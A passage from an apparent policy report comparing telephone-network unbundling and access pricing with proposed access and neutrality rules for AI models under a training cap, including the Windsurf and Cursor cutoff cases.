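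A fair price would exclude the value that the cap creates, just as a FRAND royalty should exclude the $5 switching cost in the earlier example. If an incumbent charged $10 for a certain amount of API use before lawmakers announced the cap, and $30 after the cap removed its competition, the better starting point would be $10, adjusted for changes in computing costs.

There would be few comparable deals for a weights licence, and private agreements between an incumbent and its investors or cloud partners may reflect favours that an outsider cannot offer. The top-down method would seldom help, because an application may depend on a single model, leaving no stack of royalties to divide. Telephone regulators also had few market prices to use, so they calculated charges from the network's costs.

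## Opening telephone networks to rivals

The local loop is the wire between a customer's home and the nearest telephone exchange, which connects it to the rest of the network. Laying a second wire to every house costs so much that few newcomers have tried. Starting with the United States in 1996, many governments made established telephone companies rent parts of their networks to competitors, a policy called unbundling. Supporters hoped that these competitors would later build their own networks. An access duty for AI would raise the same question of whether renting a model would prepare a company to train its own or leave it dependent on the model's owner.

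### What the 1996 Act made companies rent out

The *Telecommunications Act of 1996* gave newcomers three ways into the U.S. local telephone market. They could build a network and connect it to the incumbent's, so that each company's customers could call the other's. They could buy the incumbent's finished service at a wholesale discount and resell it under their own name. Or they could lease individual parts of the incumbent's network, such as the loop or the switch that routes calls. A newcomer that leased all the parts could sell telephone service without owning a network.

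*Additional Obligations of Incumbent Local Exchange Carriers*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, required incumbents to lease parts of their networks "at any technically feasible point" and on nondiscriminatory terms. According to FindLaw's copy of the Act, incumbents also had to make room in their exchanges for rivals' equipment unless they convinced the state regulator that space or technical problems prevented it.

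The duty was limited because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, had to consider whether lacking a part would "impair" a newcomer's ability to offer its planned service. Crandall, Ingraham and Singer (2004), in *Do Unbundling Policies Discourage CLEC Facilities-Based Investment* (a CLEC, or competitive local exchange carrier, is a newcomer), point out that this made the duty depend on the newcomer's business plan. State regulators set the rents using a method the FCC prescribed.

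### The retreat of 2004 and 2005

The incumbents went to court over the list of parts and the rents. In January 1999 the Supreme Court upheld most of the rules but told the FCC to reconsider which parts incumbents had to share (FCC, 1999). In May 2002 the Court approved the pricing method in Verizon v. FCC. Later that month the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the FCC's revised list.

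The FCC's *Review of the Section 251 Unbundling Obligations of Incumbent Local Exchange Carriers* (2003) was another attempt, with a new test for impairment, a new list and a role for the states in applying the test. The FCC also freed most new broadband networks from the duty to share. In March 2004 the D.C. Circuit struck down much of this version too, partly because the FCC had handed the states decisions that Congress had given to the FCC.

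The FCC then ended the requirement that incumbents lease switches to rivals for serving homes and small businesses. The change took effect in March 2005, and rivals got a year to move their existing customers. Incumbents still had to lease ordinary loops. A rival that had leased everything now had to install a switch, negotiate a commercial price or leave the market.

The FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* (2008) reports that the number of lines rivals leased from incumbents peaked at 21.5 million in June 2004, about one in eight of the incumbents' total, and fell to 9.7 million by the end of 2007.

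| Millions of lines | December 1999 | June 2004 | December 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leased with a switch | 0.5 | 17.1 | 5.5 |
| Leased without a switch | 1.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Rivals' own lines, over television cable | 0.3 | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| Rivals' own lines, other | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Almost all of the decline was in lines leased together with a switch. Some of it came from mergers. Incumbents bought AT&T and MCI, two of the largest companies leasing lines, and the FCC then counted those companies' lines in the buyers' territories as the incumbents' own.

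Taking away the leased switches did not lead many of the rivals that used them to build their own networks. After 2004, the number of lines that rivals owned grew only through cable companies, which already had wires into homes for television. Other rivals owned fewer lines at the end of 2007 than at the peak of leasing, although the mergers also affect this figure.

### Three ways to set the rent

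How much a tenant pays depends on what the regulator thinks the price is for. Suppose an incumbent charges households $30 a month. For each customer, it spends $5 on marketing, billing and other retail work and $13 on supplying the line, which leaves a profit of $12. Suppose also that there are no shared overheads, and that every customer the tenant wins would otherwise have bought from the incumbent.

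| Method | Formula | Monthly rent | Usually favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking cost (TELRIC) | Cost per line of an efficient new network + share of common costs | $13 | Tenants |
| Retail price minus avoided cost | Retail price − retail costs the incumbent saves | $30 − $5 = $25 | The incumbent |
| Efficient component pricing rule | Direct cost of access + profit lost on the incumbent's own sales | $13 + $12 = $25 | The incumbent |

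The FCC chose **total element long-run incremental cost (TELRIC)** as the basis for pricing leased parts of the network. TELRIC is what an efficient company would spend to build and run the part today, including a return on capital, regardless of what the incumbent originally paid. If that comes to $13 a line but an older network actually costs $18, its owner loses $5 on every line it leases. If construction has become more expensive since the network was built, the owner gains instead.

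The economist Robert Willig, in *Investment Is Appropriately Stimulated by TELRIC*, argues that this gives incumbents the incentives of a competitive market, where companies earn nothing extra for having overpaid in the past. But rivals can lease by the month and leave when they like. *Mandatory Unbundling and Irreversible Investment in Telecom Networks* argues that the incumbent therefore carries a risk that the lease price does not cover. For example, if an incumbent spends $10 million on equipment in each of two towns and only one town wants the service, rivals will lease only there. If the lease price is based on the cost of the equipment in that town, the incumbent never recovers what it spent in the other. An AI developer that had several failed training runs before producing one good model could make the same complaint.

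The 1996 Act used **retail price minus avoided cost** for companies that resold the incumbent's finished service. The incumbent keeps its $12 profit whoever serves the customer. A reseller can undercut the incumbent only by doing the retail work for less than $5, so customers save little even if the original $30 price was too high.

The **efficient component pricing rule**, which Willig helped to develop, treats the incumbent's lost profit as a cost of giving access. In this example it gives the same rent as retail-minus. If half the tenant's customers would not have bought from the incumbent, the average lost profit drops to $6 and the rent to $19. Under the rule, a newcomer can enter only if it does its part of the job more cheaply than the incumbent, which avoids waste. But the rule also protects monopoly profit, so it works best where a regulator already controls the retail price. The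 FCC did not allow incumbents to include lost profit in the rent for leased parts.

Under the efficient component pricing rule, companies seeking access to a grandfathered model would pay for the value that the cap creates. TELRIC would exclude that value by basing the price on the cost of an efficient replacement. Where training costs fall quickly, though, that price could soon be far below what the owner spent.

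### When the wholesale price leaves no room

The usual test for a margin squeeze, described earlier in connection with European law, is whether the incumbent's own retail business could survive on the gap between its wholesale and retail prices:

*margin squeeze if retail price − wholesale price < the incumbent's own retail cost*

A tenant as efficient as the incumbent just breaks even when the wholesale price is $25 and the retail price is $30. If the incumbent cuts its retail price to $27 but keeps the wholesale price at $25, a tenant that matches the cut loses $3 on each customer. Households benefit from the cut for as long as it lasts, so a regulator has to distinguish a squeeze from ordinary price competition. Retail-minus pricing avoids this problem because a $27 retail price would automatically lower the wholesale price to $22.

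American law gives companies that rent access to an incumbent's network less protection than European law does. In Pacific Bell v. linkLine (2009), internet providers that bought broadband connections from the incumbent sued it for leaving them too small a margin. The US Supreme Court ruled that this alone is not grounds for an antitrust suit if the incumbent has no antitrust duty to sell the wholesale service. An American start-up squeezed by an AI incumbent's API prices would therefore probably need a rule in the cap statute to protect it.

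### The ladder of investment

The British economist Martin Cave proposed a way to move rivals from renting an incumbent's network to building their own. *Investment incentives and local loop prices* (Cave, 2005) applies it to broadband. A newcomer starts by reselling the incumbent's complete service. As it gains customers, it provides its own core network, then the links from that network to the local exchanges, and then the exchange equipment that sends data over telephone wires. By that stage it rents only the loop, which it might eventually replace with a new wire or a radio link.

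Cave suggests charging rivals little at first for the parts of the network that are hardest to copy, then raising the charge once they have enough customers to build their own. Wholesale prices also have to differ enough to make it worthwhile for rivals to move to services that require more of their own equipment. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, widened the price gap between these services and the more complete ones. British Telecom (BT), the incumbent, agreed not to cut the price of one of its more complete services until rivals had taken over 1.5 million loops, since a cut would have given them less reason to install equipment.

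A rival that profits from renting the incumbent's network has little reason to build its own, because building means giving up that profit. *A Critical Review of the "Ladder of Investment" Approach* (Bourreau, Doğan and Manant, 2010) calls this the replacement effect. Suppose a rival could earn €10 million a year from its own network, which would cost €8 million a year. If it couldn't rent, it would build and make a profit of €2 million. If it can make a profit of €4 million by renting, it will keep renting until the rent rises by more than €2 million or the regulator withdraws the offer.

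Bourreau and colleagues, whose work France Telecom funded, say the ladder therefore works only if renting brings lasting benefits, such as customers, a reputation and knowledge of the market, and if the regulator can remove each lower rung once tenants can manage without it. European regulators mostly kept several rungs available at once, arguing that conditions differed from place to place. This helped tenants in rural areas but weakened the incentive to build.

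### American evidence on renting and building

Crandall and colleagues compared American states in 2000 and 2001 to test whether cheap leasing discouraged newcomers from building their own lines. Rents and construction costs varied between states. Where rents were high relative to the cost of building, the number of lines newcomers owned grew faster relative to the number they leased. The result was statistically significant in every comparison of growth.

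This is weaker evidence against the ladder theory than Crandall and colleagues suggest. High rents discourage leasing, so newcomers' own lines can become a larger share of the lines they use even if nobody builds any more. Two years is also a short time to rent lines, win customers and then build.

Willig found that incumbents invested more in states where rents were lower, the opposite of what they had predicted. A 1% lower rent was associated with about 2.1% to 2.9% more investment. AT&T, then a major tenant of the local networks, had submitted the underlying study to the FCC.

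Willig points to DSL, which carries broadband over ordinary telephone wires. Incumbents had developed it by the early 1990s but, in this account, held it back because it would have undercut their expensive business data lines. They rolled it out after cable companies and companies leasing the incumbents' lines started to offer broadband. This fits the idea that competition forces incumbents to invest, though competition from cable alone might have had the same effect.

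Willig also reports that AT&T built more of its own local network in the states where it leased more. A ladder would produce this pattern, but AT&T might simply have leased and built more wherever it had more customers.

### European investment and British broadband

Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, tried to account for how regulation and investment affect each other. They followed more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European Union countries from 1997 to 2006. They measured each company's physical assets and counted how many of five kinds of access rule each country had adopted. To isolate the effect of the rules, they used influences on regulation that should not directly change investment, such as rules in similar countries and the governing parties' attitudes to Europe. Without this adjustment, they found no significant effect of the rules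 on investment.

With it, a typical tightening of access rules reduced incumbents' infrastructure by about 47% in the long run and increased newcomers' total by about 96%. Incumbents had much more infrastructure to begin with, so Grajek and Röller put the net loss at €16.4 billion across the EU. Newcomers invested more as a group but less per company, which suggests that easy access attracted many small companies that rented network capacity instead of a few large ones that built their own. The evidence on individual companies is statistically weaker.

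The size of the loss is doubtful. Grajek and Röller treat changes in logarithms as percentage changes, which is accurate only for small changes. An exact conversion gives a fall of about 37% for incumbents and a rise of about 160% for newcomers. At the sample's average asset values, this reduces the net loss per country from about €660 million to about €130 million. Deutsche Telekom, the German incumbent, helped fund the research.

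Grajek and Röller also found that regulators tended to make access easier when incumbents invested more, which may be the more useful finding. They cite American research in which rents in 2002 were lower where incumbents had spent more in the late 1990s. This pattern could explain Willig's result even if low rents encouraged no one to invest. It would also worry an AI developer, which might expect a stricter access duty as soon as its model succeeded.

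*Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014) uses quarterly figures from BT's 5,587 local exchanges in Britain from 2005 to 2009. To control a customer's line, or local loop, a rival had to install its own equipment in the exchange, which cost about £100,000 per exchange. Rivals that did this had 2% of broadband subscribers at the end of 2005 and 38% four years later. Over the same period, the share served through bitstream, a BT wholesale service that required little equipment, fell from 41% to 15%.

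Nardotto and colleagues tracked exchanges in England and Wales before and after rivals installed equipment there, controlling for the national rise in broadband use. Early on, a rival's entry raised the share of lines with broadband by about 2.5 percentage points. The effect shrank and was negative by the end of 2009, so unbundling seems to have brought people broadband sooner but added few subscribers in the long run. Areas with cable had a more lasting gain of about two percentage points.

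The clearest benefit was speed. In about a million tests from 2009, customers of tenants with their own equipment had connections about 19% faster than BT's customers had, after adjusting for distance from the exchange and time of day. BT's own lines were no faster where it faced such tenants. The improvement came from companies that controlled enough of the connection to offer a different service, which bitstream tenants could not easily do.

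British rivals had therefore come to rely on more of their own infrastructure, but they still rented the loop. *The ladder of investment in Europe, in retrospect and prospect* (Cave, 2014) concludes that the approach probably brought benefits compared with the most likely alternative. The British figures support that conclusion if the aim was better service, but they do not show that rivals went on to replace the incumbent's wires.

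### Slow service and the creation of Openreach

An incumbent required to supply rivals can still lose their orders, repair their lines last or take months to find space for their equipment. It can give an innocent explanation for each delay, and customers usually blame the rival because it sends them the bill. The Trinko lawsuit, discussed earlier, began after Verizon failed to fill competitors' orders.

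Deliberately poor quality is just as hard to prove. In Nardotto and colleagues' tests, bitstream connections were about 17% slower than BT's own. Some people alleged that BT was slowing its rivals down, but having two companies manage one line could also have caused the difference.

In 2005, after years of disputes over discrimination, Ofcom accepted BT's offer to put its local network into a separate division called Openreach. BT's retail business and its competitors would both get their lines from Openreach. BT still owned Openreach, so the group still profited when its own retail business won customers. In 2017 BT agreed to turn Openreach into a legally separate company within the group.

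Nardotto and colleagues judged the 2005 separation a success and wrote in 2014 that nobody had submitted a discrimination claim since then. Their account is hard to reconcile with the allegations about slow lines, unless nobody took those allegations to the regulator.

An AI incumbent could likewise slow a rival's requests or give new versions of the model to its own chatbot first. A similar separation would put the team that runs the model in its own division and make the chatbot business use the same API as everybody else. A regulator could then directly compare the waiting times and release dates for the chatbot business and its rivals. But the people who improve the model would be less free to work with the people who build products with it.

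### A ladder under a training cap

AI may have its own ladder. A company could start by building on an incumbent's API, then fine-tune the model, then run licensed weights on its own chips, and finally train a model from scratch. How many of these steps it can take depends on which model it rents.

A company that rents access to a model at the training cap may eventually train its own. A regulator could therefore follow Cave and start with low access prices that rise on a published schedule, or end the duty to provide access on a fixed date.

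With a grandfathered model, the law blocks the last step, so if the regulator raises the price, the tenant can only pay more, pass the cost on or leave. Cave's approach would justify regulating the price for as long as tenants have no adequate substitute. For an AI tenant, a substitute would have to come from better training methods, rather than from a cheaper wire or a radio link as in telephony.

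A company that rents a grandfathered model can still learn to build at-cap models. Renting brings in revenue and shows which tasks customers will pay for. The company can practice preparing data and testing results by fine-tuning, and it can learn to serve a large model cheaply by running licensed weights. But it could do all of this for years without learning to pre-train a model, just as a company could resell telephone service without learning to lay cable. The disclosure of training methods, discussed in connection with Bell's patents, would help more with pre-training.

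The replacement effect could also be stronger under a cap. A company with cheap access to a grandfathered model may see no point in training a weaker one. If the regulator withdrew access to force the company to train its own, the company's customers would lose the better model and might move to the incumbent. A gentler incentive would be to discount access for companies that spend a set share of their revenue on training, though the regulator would have to verify the spending.

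## The Windsurf cutoff and proposals for neutral model access

A company that builds on an AI model usually has only a contract, which the provider may be able to end within days, whereas telephone companies that leased an incumbent's lines had a legal right to them. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of its supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a coding start-up, with less than a week's notice.

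Supporters of a neutrality rule cite the case as a reason to forbid providers from unreasonably varying access, price, speed or quality between similar customers, including their own products. Critics answer that competition between models already protects the companies that build on them, an argument that a training cap could weaken.

### How Windsurf lost access to Claude

Windsurf sold a coding agent, a program that writes and reviews software at a user's request. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports that the company had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by April 2025. By default, its customers used a version of Claude that Windsurf had fine-tuned. Anthropic was therefore Windsurf's main supplier, but it also competed with Windsurf by selling its own coding agent, Claude Code.

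In April OpenAI began talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, and on May 5 news outlets reported a deal. About four weeks later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would cut nearly all the capacity it supplied directly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet.

Windsurf described the effects in a notice to users, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now published under the name of Cognition, which later bought Windsurf. Free and trial users lost direct access to these models. Paying users faced possible shortages but kept access because Windsurf could buy some capacity from other companies that hosted Claude. Windsurf also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage people to use it.

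Users could still use Claude in Windsurf by entering an access key from their own Anthropic account. This had been the only way to use the newest model, Claude Sonnet 4, there even before the cutoff. Some customers left. The founder of one start-up had already moved to Cursor, a competing coding tool, because Claude 4 was easier to use there, according to The American Bazaar.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the cutoff. A spokesperson said it was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned limited computing resources. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) presented OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf as the main reason. The two explanations are compatible, because a company short of chips has to choose whom to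 serve. But Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

OpenAI never completed the purchase, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. In July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leading staff in a $2.4 billion deal. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. On July 16, two days after that purchase was announced, Windsurf said that all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing suggests that OpenAI's involvement contributed more to the cutoff than the shortage of chips did, although Anthropic could have added capacity in the six weeks after the cutoff.

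### Cursor, xAI and OpenAI

In January 2026, engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that they could no longer use Claude in Cursor. Kylie Robison of the publication Core Memory broke the story from a staff memo by xAI co-founder Tony Wu. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* quotes Wu as writing that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was applying a new policy to "all its major competitors". Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* reports that Wu expected the change to lower productivity but also push xAI to build its own coding models.

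Ramzanali and Rajan call Anthropic's cutoff of xAI an abuse of its position as a gatekeeper, because Anthropic had blocked its customer's customer. Later reporting makes the case less clear. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* relays a report in The Information that xAI had distilled Claude for months, then continued through personal accounts and an intermediary after the cutoff. Kay's original report, *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It*, cites six people involved in the work for the claim that xAI continued. If they are right, Anthropic had a reason to act against xAI that it never had against Windsurf. The reports do not establish how much Anthropic knew when it cut xAI off.

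By August xAI was part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14 (Cursor, 2026), paying $60 billion in shares. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end its supply contract with Cursor on November 12 and provide no new models in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would obey its terms because Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. It also wanted more assurance about how Astra, its next model, would be used as AI became more capable.

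OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, compared with less than a week for Windsurf, but it withheld new models immediately. The loss may still have mattered less to Cursor than to Windsurf. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic. He had an incentive to play down the loss, but Cursor offered several other models, including the Grok models it had developed with its new owner. Developers could also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys.

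Anthropic made the opposite decision and promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. It did not say why, but Claude was the most heavily used family of models there, and Anthropic had been renting chips from SpaceX since May. IDC (2026), a market research company, thinks the value of those chips may have influenced the decision. So, unlike Windsurf, which had no chips to offer, a customer with something its supplier needs may keep its access without a neutrality rule.

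### The AI Neutrality statute, clause by clause

Ramzanali and Rajan published their proposal, with a sample statute for Congress, through the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group. The statute would bind anyone who offers a foundation model, their term for a general-purpose model that others can adapt, and anyone who owns or controls such a provider. It sets no minimum size or market share, so a start-up would have the same duties as Anthropic. Its definition of a foundation model is much broader than the term suggests and would include a spam filter, because it covers AI that uses statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs.

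The main clause forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers. It covers prices, discounts, speed, usage limits, reliability and the model versions each customer can use. Ramzanali and Rajan adapted the wording from the Communications Act of 1934, which governs American telephone companies. Providers could still charge more for faster service, as long as the tiers were not themselves unreasonably discriminatory.

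The statute doesn't define "similarly situated". Two legal-software companies that send similar requests, buy the same tier and present similar security risks would presumably qualify. A hospital that needs answers within a second might not be similarly situated to a publisher that can wait overnight. Much of the rule's effect would depend on how courts or regulators interpreted the term.

Another clause makes clear that customers include the provider's own businesses, its investors, companies it has invested in, and its partners. For example, OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, which makes legal software using OpenAI's models. Under this clause, OpenAI could not use that investment as a reason to favour Harvey over a similar legal-software company.

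Five practices would be illegal in themselves:

- bundling a model with a product that customers do not need in order to use it
- favouring the provider's own businesses or affiliates when computing capacity is scarce
- charging customers for switching to another model or using several at once
- using an outside app's confidential business information to compete with it
- making access depend on any of these practices

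The clause on scarce capacity addresses a real risk. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an FTC investigation which found that a large cloud company had prioritized an AI developer it partnered with over a start-up when supplying chips.

Providers would have to publish all their prices, their reasons for denying service and their policies on service quality. This would help customers discover that they had paid more than the listed price, but it would not reveal an unannounced delay, and the statute requires no regular measurements.

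Exceptions let providers refuse companies controlled by foreign adversaries or named on sanctions and security lists, and comply with other laws and court orders. Ramzanali and Rajan also want providers to be free to respond to fraud and security threats, but the draft wording does not achieve this. It includes protecting against malicious activity in a list of things the law does not *require* providers to do. Read literally, that excuses a provider from guarding against an attacker but does not permit it to refuse the attacker service, so Congress would need to rewrite the wording.

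The proposal does not specify who would enforce it. Congress could choose the FTC, the FCC or a new agency, and could also let states and private companies sue. Ramzanali and Rajan consider three ways to proceed without a new statute. They expect an FTC rule to provoke litigation, remedies in antitrust cases to deal with only one company at a time, and voluntary promises to fail without political pressure.

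European law does not fill the gap either. The EU's cloud-switching rules protect customers who leave a provider but not customers whom the provider drops, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026). *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) reports that the European Commission has decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services.

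### How the statute would have treated Windsurf

Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that Anthropic could not lawfully have cut Windsurf off, charged it more or limited its requests. Their strongest evidence would be that Cursor, which sold a similar product, kept its access. Kaplan also explained the cutoff by pointing to Windsurf's prospective owner rather than anything Windsurf had done.

The capacity defence would depend on who received the chips that Windsurf had been using. If they went to Claude Code, Anthropic would have broken the clause on scarce capacity. If they went to unaffiliated customers, that clause would not apply, and Anthropic would have to show under the main clause that its choice was reasonable. Cutting capacity evenly for all similar customers would be much easier to defend than withdrawing nearly all capacity from one.

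The question would have been harder if OpenAI had completed its purchase of Windsurf. Anthropic could then have argued that Windsurf was no longer comparable to an independent coding tool, because it might pass Claude's answers to OpenAI's researchers. The statute does not address this argument. A regulator might accept contractual limits and audits as adequate safeguards while the sale was still uncertain, and allow Anthropic to refuse access only after evidence of misuse.

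OpenAI's refusal to supply Cursor would test that approach. Withholding Astra from Cursor while selling it to similar tools would be a difference in version availability. OpenAI could point to actual breaches by Musk's other companies, but Cursor had not committed those breaches. Whether the refusal was unreasonable would probably depend on how much SpaceX controlled Cursor's use of the models and whether OpenAI could audit that use.

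Windsurf would also have needed a quick remedy. Within about six weeks of the cutoff, OpenAI's purchase of the company had collapsed and Windsurf had two new deals. The Commission, by comparison, took nearly eight months to restore rivals' access to WhatsApp. The sample statute sets neither a minimum notice period nor a procedure for temporary orders, so a start-up could lose its customers before winning its case.

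A later dispute shows why the price comparison could be difficult too. Anthropic sells subscriptions for a flat monthly fee, and people had been using them to run outside agent tools. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped covering that use. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee as saying that the company was prioritizing customers who used its own products and API because capacity was limited. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that Anthropic allowed outside tools again in May, but with a separate monthly credit.

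One developer quoted by VentureBeat said that a month of heavy Claude Code use could easily cost more than $1,000 through the API. The top subscription cost $200. A rival coding tool that paid API prices would lose more than $800 on such a customer if it charged the same $200. Anthropic could answer that most subscribers use much less, and that it controls how fast Claude Code works. A regulator would have to compare the average cost of serving each group before deciding whether the different treatment was unreasonable.

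### Duties only for gatekeepers

Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, propose a narrower scheme called Neutral Inference. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. They would regulate a provider only if evidence showed that it acted as a gatekeeper, which requires three conditions:

- Other companies' products rely on the service, and switching would be costly or make them worse.
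- The provider also sells products that compete with those companies.
- It can harm them without changing its prices, for example by slowing their requests or holding back features.

These conditions are easier to meet than the essential-facilities test. An app developer must show only that the provider's conduct materially raises the developer's costs or makes it less able to compete, not that the model is indispensable. Besanson and Celani expect small, lasting disadvantages to be more common than open refusals. A provider may prefer to keep rival apps in business but weak, since they make its model more useful without threatening its own products.

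A gatekeeper would have three duties. It could not give its own products materially better service than similar outside customers, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk. It would have to keep records of how its AI agents chose between outside tools and services, including whether a commercial relationship affected the choice. It would also have to offer similar buyers non-discriminatory terms and a fast way to settle disputes.

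Auditors would send repeated test requests and compare results for the same region, workload and service tier. One measure is the 95th-percentile delay, the time within which 95% of requests receive an answer. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating a difference of more than 15% that persists over a rolling seven-day period, unless the provider has documented an objective reason. If the provider's own coding tool had a delay of 2 seconds and an outside tool had 2.4, the 20% gap would exceed the 15% threshold.

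The audit would have to allow for legitimate reasons a provider's own product might be faster, such as running in the same data centre as the model. Besanson and Celani would control for such differences and examine the gap that remained. A provider could stay under a fixed threshold by keeping every rival 14% slower. Regulators could therefore treat a gap below the threshold as suspicious if it lasted for months and always favoured the provider.

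The audit addresses a problem that the Vanderbilt statute leaves largely to complaints, even though outside customers can rarely see why their requests are slow. But it might not have protected Windsurf in time. Somebody would first have had to show that Anthropic was a gatekeeper. The departure of customers who wanted Claude would have supported that finding, but Windsurf's ability to promote Gemini within days would have counted against it. The audit also counts refused requests, so it might have detected the loss of most of Windsurf's capacity, but only after a week of measurements. For faster protection, Windsurf would have had to rely on the duty to offer fair terms.

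Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra make an earlier and more general case for non-discrimination in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). They argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards concentration. They want competition authorities to stop power over models from spreading into the markets for products built on them, and regulators to set standards for leading models that include non-discrimination. They focus on the most capable models, whereas the Vanderbilt statute would apply to every provider.

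### Rival developers and models under a cap

None of these proposals would clearly help a company that wants to train a competing model. The main clause of the Vanderbilt statute protects customers of every kind, so a rival developer could invoke it to buy ordinary API access. Ramzanali and Wheeler similarly say that a provider should not cut off a customer because the two compete in other areas. But a provider that forbade all its customers to train competing models on its models' answers could argue that it was treating everyone alike, even though the ban mattered only to rivals.

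Besanson and Celani focus on protecting the markets for products built on models. A rival developer that sold such a product might benefit, but Besanson and Celani would not require a gatekeeper to help it train a new model. Korinek and Vipra are also concerned with downstream markets. Neither the Vanderbilt statute nor Neutral Inference would give anyone a copy of the weights, and neither includes a training cap.

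Both could still apply to models under a cap. One important gap is that they regulate differences between customers, not the general level of prices, so an incumbent could charge its own chatbot division and outside companies the same inflated rate. Maurer and Scotchmer raised this problem about the St. Louis crossings. A cap statute would also need some limit on the price.

The neutrality proposals would also let an incumbent refuse to sell access at all. The Vanderbilt statute applies to models that a provider offers, so a company that used a grandfathered model only for its own research would have no outside customers to treat equally. If it put the model into a chatbot but not an API, it might argue that it offered only the chatbot. An access duty would have to state whether the owner must offer the model to others.

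### The dispute over natural monopoly

A neutrality rule is easiest to justify if companies have few good models to choose from. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and Anthropic investor, that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. Among coding tools, the three leading models had 86%.

A common measure of market concentration is the sum of the squared market shares. For these four shares the sum is 2,834, and under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. But no company came close to the 65% share that lawyers often associate with monopoly, and OpenAI had held half the market as recently as the end of 2023, so the few leaders' positions can change quickly.

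The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that such concentration may be inherent in the technology. A natural monopoly exists when one company can supply a market more cheaply than several can:

*C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q = Q₁ + Q₂*

Here *C* is the cost of producing a given quantity. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving all its customers costs another $2 billion. One company would spend $3 billion, while two companies that each trained a model and served half the customers would spend $4 billion between them. If their models were identical, competition could push prices down to the cost of serving each request, leaving neither able to recover its training costs. A company with more users may also collect more data, improve its model and attract still more users.

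Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that a competitor can wait rather than match the leader's spending. Each further improvement at the frontier takes disproportionately more computation, while training methods become more efficient, so an equally good model costs far less to train about six months later. They cite DeepSeek v3, which matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. Several companies give such models away, which limits what the leaders can charge.

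They also doubt that user data gives leaders a lasting advantage. Models now improve mainly through reinforcement learning, in which an AI system attempts problems in a virtual environment and a program rewards successful answers. Progress therefore depends more on engineers who can build good environments than on records of past conversations.

Goldstein and Salib add that some market power may be useful because temporary profits reward innovation. They oppose utility-style controls on price and quality, and would do nothing for now even if a company gained market power. Their objection applies less strongly to a neutrality rule, which lets providers set their own prices. Still, a company earns less from inventing a feature if it must immediately share it with competing apps.

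Ramzanali and Rajan accept that the leader may change often, but argue that a series of short monopolies can still do lasting harm. Windsurf lost customers because its access to Claude was restricted for a few weeks, which gives their argument some support. Cursor's experience with OpenAI is evidence against it, since most of Cursor's traffic already went to other models. Whether a model is a bottleneck seems to depend less on its maker's total sales than on how many of a particular product's customers insist on it.

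In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) objects to regulating before there is evidence of significant harm. Nokia and BlackBerry once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones, then lost their position to the iPhone and Android. Barnett also finds that AI developers funded by large technology companies, as OpenAI is by Microsoft, usually work with several partners. The investors' money and chips help newcomers enter. This is a good reason not to condemn such partnerships automatically, but it has little bearing on what a developer may do to the companies that use its model.

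### Replies that depend on free entry

The fast-follower argument depends most on the freedom to train. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is grandfathered under a limit of 10^24. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier example, a newcomer would need a little over four years to match it lawfully, more than eight times Goldstein and Salib's six months. Meanwhile, the owner could keep improving its model, and the MIRI draft's restrictions on research would slow the newcomer's development of better methods.

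The same argument could become stronger for models trained at the cap, because competitors can catch up with a leader that has to stop scaling. App developers may then have more equivalent models to choose from. But if the cap were as high as Aguirre's, only companies that could pay more than $1 billion for a training run could supply those models quickly.

Goldstein and Salib's point about user data would mostly still hold under a cap, because it is about what makes training effective. But reinforcement learning also uses computation, so a newcomer would have to fit both pre-training and reinforcement learning under one limit, whereas the owner of a grandfathered model would start with a larger pre-trained model and could use the additional training allowance in the MIRI draft.

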